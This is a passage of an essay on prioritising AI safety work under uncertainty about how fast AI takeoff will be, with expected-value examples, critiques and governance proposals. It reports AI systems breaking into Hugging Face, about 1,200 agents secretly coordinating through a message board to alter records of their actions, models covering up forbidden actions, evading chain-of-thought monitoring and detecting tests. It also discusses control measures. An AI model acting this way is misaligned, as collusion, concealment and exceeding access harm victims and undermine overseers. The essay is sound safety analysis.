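If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, a project specialised for it needs quite a large advantage over the alternative, but not an absurd one. If ten times as many people already worked on slow takeoff as on fast takeoff, the shortage of people working on fast takeoff could provide that advantage. If the chance is 5%, the same shortage would provide only about half of the advantage needed.

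Specialised projects are harder to justify when the alternative is a broad project. Suppose that A would do twice as much good as C in a fast takeoff but is only a third as likely to succeed. Even if a fast takeoff were certain, A's expected value would be two-thirds of C's, so C is the better choice at every probability. A specialised project is worth choosing only if it does much better than broad work in a fast takeoff.

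Much alignment work is broad in this sense. Of the four failures that researchers most often connect with a fast takeoff, only Soares's version of the sharp left turn depends on a sudden jump. Better ways to catch a deceptive model, or to check the systems that train its successors, would also help in a slow takeoff.

The ratio applies only to the next researcher's choice of scenario. If each doubling of the workforce brings the same gain, a community should divide its people between scenarios in proportion to each scenario's probability multiplied by the value of success in it. If fast takeoff has a 20% probability and success is worth the same in both cases, a fifth of them should specialise in fast takeoff. If success there were worth four times as much, half of them should.

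### Vinding's objections

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding argues that people move too hastily from believing that AI will dominate the future to believing that people should mainly do technical research on fast takeoff. He objects that people often assume the second belief when several other conclusions would fit equally well, though he doesn't call that belief unreasonable.

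Vinding thinks AI is more likely to come to dominate over decades or even centuries than suddenly, partly because of trends in hardware and economic growth. He also argues that a slow takeoff could lock in bad values just as permanently as a fast one, and that people might have a better chance of preventing this without doing accidental harm. He therefore rejects the idea that a fast takeoff matters more because the stakes are higher.

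The point about stakes is good. In the worked example, a fast takeoff doesn't automatically make project A more valuable than project B. His case for doubting a fast takeoff is weaker now, since a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need faster growth in hardware or the economy, and METR has measured an acceleration inside one company. But the argument holds as long as there is a fair chance of a slow takeoff, and there still is.

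Vinding adds that a fast takeoff could involve a whole economy of machines. Laws, institutions and shared values could influence many systems at once. Some people prefer to prepare for a single dominant system because influencing one sounds easier than influencing thousands, but they would have to guess which system would win and could easily guess wrong.

That guess is easier than it used to be. A handful of companies build the leading models, and most of their models have similar designs, so a good alignment method could spread between them. Institutions, however, are slow to build, so it is better to start building them before a takeoff than during one.

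He would also like more people to consider options outside technical safety and AI governance, such as saving money, building a movement or improving diplomatic relations. These would keep their value if current views of AI turned out to be wrong, but they take time to pay off. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Nine years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5, while one year would add at most 25%. Building resources is therefore worth doing alongside direct work, but not instead of it if takeoff might begin in 2027.

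### Other reasons for doubt

Critics can also multiply the premises together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI automates AI research, a 50% chance that progress then explodes, a 50% chance that the resulting systems could overpower human safeguards, and a 40% chance that their faults would appear too late to correct. If each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, the chance of all four is:

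0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8%

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes the earlier premises are true. People often forget this and get an answer that is too low. For example, an AI capable enough to cause an intelligence explosion is more likely than an average AI to be able to get past safeguards.

A more useful reply is that few projects need all four premises. Checking the work of AI researchers inside a company needs only the first, so on these figures it has an 80% chance of being relevant, ten times that of a project that needs all four. Williams similarly divides the usual view into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation, and observes that each combines a claim about where AI is heading with one about how fast. Someone who doubts only the speed still has reason to prepare for where AI is heading.

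Another objection is that researchers can't usefully study systems that don't exist yet. This is Ord's nearsightedness problem again, and it is much less serious if takeoff begins soon, which is also when the case for urgency is strongest. The dangerous systems would then probably be descendants of present language models, so experiments on those models have a reasonable chance of applying to them. If takeoff instead depends on a new paradigm twenty years away, detailed technical work now is much more likely to be wasted.

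People are also suffering from other problems now, whether or not a fast takeoff ever happens. If a fast takeoff has probability p, a project that helps only if it happens has to do 1/p times as much good in that case to match one that reduces present harms. At 20%, this is five times as much. A project with a realistic chance of preventing a global catastrophe could easily do that much good, but people preparing for a takeoff can't see whether they have succeeded, as people who reduce a present harm usually can.

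Work on present harms sometimes overlaps with work on the risks of a fast takeoff. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey lists cyber attacks by AI systems on real people, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, among the reasons for his team's recent work. Finding out why a model did these things helps its present victims and may help prevent something worse. Alignment research would do little about other harms, such as job losses, but a possible takeoff doesn't make them less important.

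Finally, the argument can seem to depend on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The probability of a fast takeoff isn't tiny on most informed estimates. Even the sceptic Ege Erdil gives an explosion about a 20% chance before 2029. The chance that a particular researcher makes the difference is far smaller. For illustration:

0.2 (fast takeoff) × 0.25 (serious misalignment) × 0.1 (a research programme finds a solution nobody else would have) × 0.5 (developers use it in time) = 0.0025

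This is 1 in 400 for the whole programme, or 1 in 40,000 for each of a hundred researchers. If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, each researcher would save 200,000 lives on average. The case doesn't depend on counting future generations, and it would still look strong if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

The weakness is that the last two factors are guesses, and nobody would notice if they were a million times too high. The calculation also supports alignment work in general more than it supports work on fast takeoff. Someone could do the same calculation for a slow takeoff, where a solution might be easier to find and developers would have more time to adopt it.

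### Is an explosion the right thing to argue about?

Almost every discussion of AI safety Noah Smith hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI development to prevent an intelligence explosion. He wrote in November 2026 that he had become increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have.

He has good reason for his doubt. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Developers need to prevent this sort of behaviour whether or not AI progress is speeding up, so someone convinced that no explosion is coming would still have reason to worry.

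The speed of takeoff is useful for deciding which safety work to do first, though it is a poor test of whether to care about AI safety at all. A company that expects ten years of gradual progress can start with whatever causes the most trouble today and learn from the results. If there is a serious chance that it has only one year, it should also work on problems that haven't caused any trouble yet.

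Arvind Narayanan reaches a similar position, although he doesn't think AI is anywhere near an intelligence explosion. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every clearly defined task, and he considers this bottleneck essential for keeping people in control. A fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, could remove it. He therefore argues that regulating such loops is more important and more practical than regulating AI by the amount of computing power used.

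### Theory and experiments

Some theorists study the worst case, looking for what would keep a system safe even if it were far more capable than its developers and were trying to deceive them. This work appeals to people who expect a sudden jump in capabilities, because it could produce a solution before anyone builds a dangerous system and doesn't require practising on a long series of weaker ones. Its main weakness is the lack of feedback, so a theorist can spend years on a model of AI that turns out to have little in common with real systems.

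Experiments on current models provide feedback within weeks and are useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, but their results can be falsely reassuring if a model detects that it is being tested.

Automated research changes the balance between the two. AI is already very good at well-defined mathematics, and Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions than people to an AI safety research problem. If this continues, AI might do most of the proofs and experiments during a takeoff. People would find it harder to delegate decisions about what a method has to guarantee and what evidence would show that it had worked. They would also need a way to check the answers before trusting an AI that might be misaligned, and Chan and colleagues describe the reliable use of AI for oversight as an unsolved problem. Clearer problem statements and better ways to check AI-written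 research therefore seem among the most valuable things to produce before a takeoff.

### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced a large change of direction in December 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

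A team that expects very rapid progress would naturally plan around eighteen months, because research that needed five years might finish after AI had taken over the laboratory's work. However, Lindsey's reasons concern models that already exist. The team needs to investigate misbehaviour now, and reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

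Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to problems where it could help directly and measure its progress. Ten months later, Google DeepMind was still reporting no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A laboratory can evidently have good reasons to choose shorter-term research without believing that a takeoff has begun.

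Anthropic's choice makes sense whether takeoff is fast or slow, since monitoring tools that work within 18 months would be useful in the first case and could be improved in the second. But if takeoff is slow, a full account of how models work might be far more useful than a few early monitors. Anthropic has unusual access to its own frontier models, so it makes sense for its team to do the urgent work. Universities and independent groups could continue the longer project.

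### Slowing down and watching closely

All of these projects treat the speed of takeoff as fixed, but governments could try to change it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or requiring safety measures such as close monitoring before a company may continue. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular AI research jobs in data centres, and running the riskiest systems on networks with no outside connection.

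Even a modest limit could help a great deal. If ability doubles every month, as in the earlier example, developers have a little over three months to finish a six-month fix. Limiting growth to one doubling every three months would give them ten months, which is enough. But the limit would have to apply to every company near the frontier of AI development, which is why Chan and colleagues want research on how to verify agreements between countries.

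Slowing down also delays medical and other benefits, and governments could abuse the power to impose a slowdown. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government hold back every company except its favourite. Countries might also threaten one another if they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. The paper therefore recommends sharing information about incidents, running war games, and making clear in advance whether and how a country would try to deter another from expanding automated research.

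Visibility into AI companies' work would be much less burdensome than slowing down, and would help people decide whether to slow down. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report figures on research and algorithmic progress, how they supervise their AI researchers, and any incidents involving internal systems. Under stronger versions, independent auditors would work inside the companies or test models before internal use. The United States already has comparable arrangements for nuclear power stations and banks.

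The worked example can show what such information might be worth. Suppose that the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, and that project A is worth 2 in a fast takeoff while project B is worth 1 otherwise. With no further information, B is better, because its expected value is 0.8 against 0.4 for A. Now suppose that company reports would move the estimate to 50% with a probability of one-third, and to 5% with a probability of two-thirds. At 50%, A is better and has an expected value of 1. At 5%, B is better and has an expected value of 0.95. The average is:

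(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.97

The reports make the work about 21% more valuable just by helping researchers choose better projects. This assumes that the reports arrive early enough for researchers to switch, so reporting rules would do much more good before an explosion than during one.

RAND, an American research organisation, recommends a similar approach for the United States. According to Clark's (2026) summary of its paper in *Import AI 473*, RAND argues that nobody knows how the next phase will go, so the country should invest now to keep its options open. Its suggestions include tracking the most advanced AI at home and abroad, developing ways to verify agreements, and writing emergency plans.

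### Preparing for more than misalignment

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even perfectly aligned AI would leave the world with many decisions to make in very little time. Rapid technological progress could produce new weapons of mass destruction, help a small group seize power, start a race for resources in space and raise the question of whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration. People could leave some of these problems to AI, but others might need solving before AI could help.

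Rough estimates in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* suggest how much could depend on this. Its two contributors, Mia and Will, estimate the chance that the future turns out close to the best possible one, assuming AI hasn't taken over. They multiply the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and then avoiding serious mistakes in working out what to aim for.

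| Full automation of AI research | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |

By these figures, preventing a takeover in 2027 would still leave about 79% to 96% of the possible value at risk. The inputs are very speculative, and Mia calls several of them "illegible guesses". The standard is also extremely high, since a future could be good without coming close to the best possible one. But anyone who accepts even part of this argument should want some people to work on power and institutions as well as alignment.

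Several of Chan and colleagues' proposals would be useful in a fast takeoff, and most of these would be useful in a slow one too. They want governments to plan for emergencies, use AI to respond faster and make sure their own AI systems obey the law. They also want citizens to have AI tools that can detect and challenge abuses of power, and they recommend better medical defences against engineered diseases.

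On these figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 would be worth about 30% to 50% more than preventing one in 2027. Leaving aside how likely each date is, a person should therefore focus on 2027 if their effect on the risk would be more than 30% to 50% larger for that date than for 2035. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can begin immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organisations exist and new researchers have finished training. The note advises funders to plan for dates nearer 2035. It tentatively suggests that people trying to improve the world after a successful takeoff plan for a date as late as 2045.
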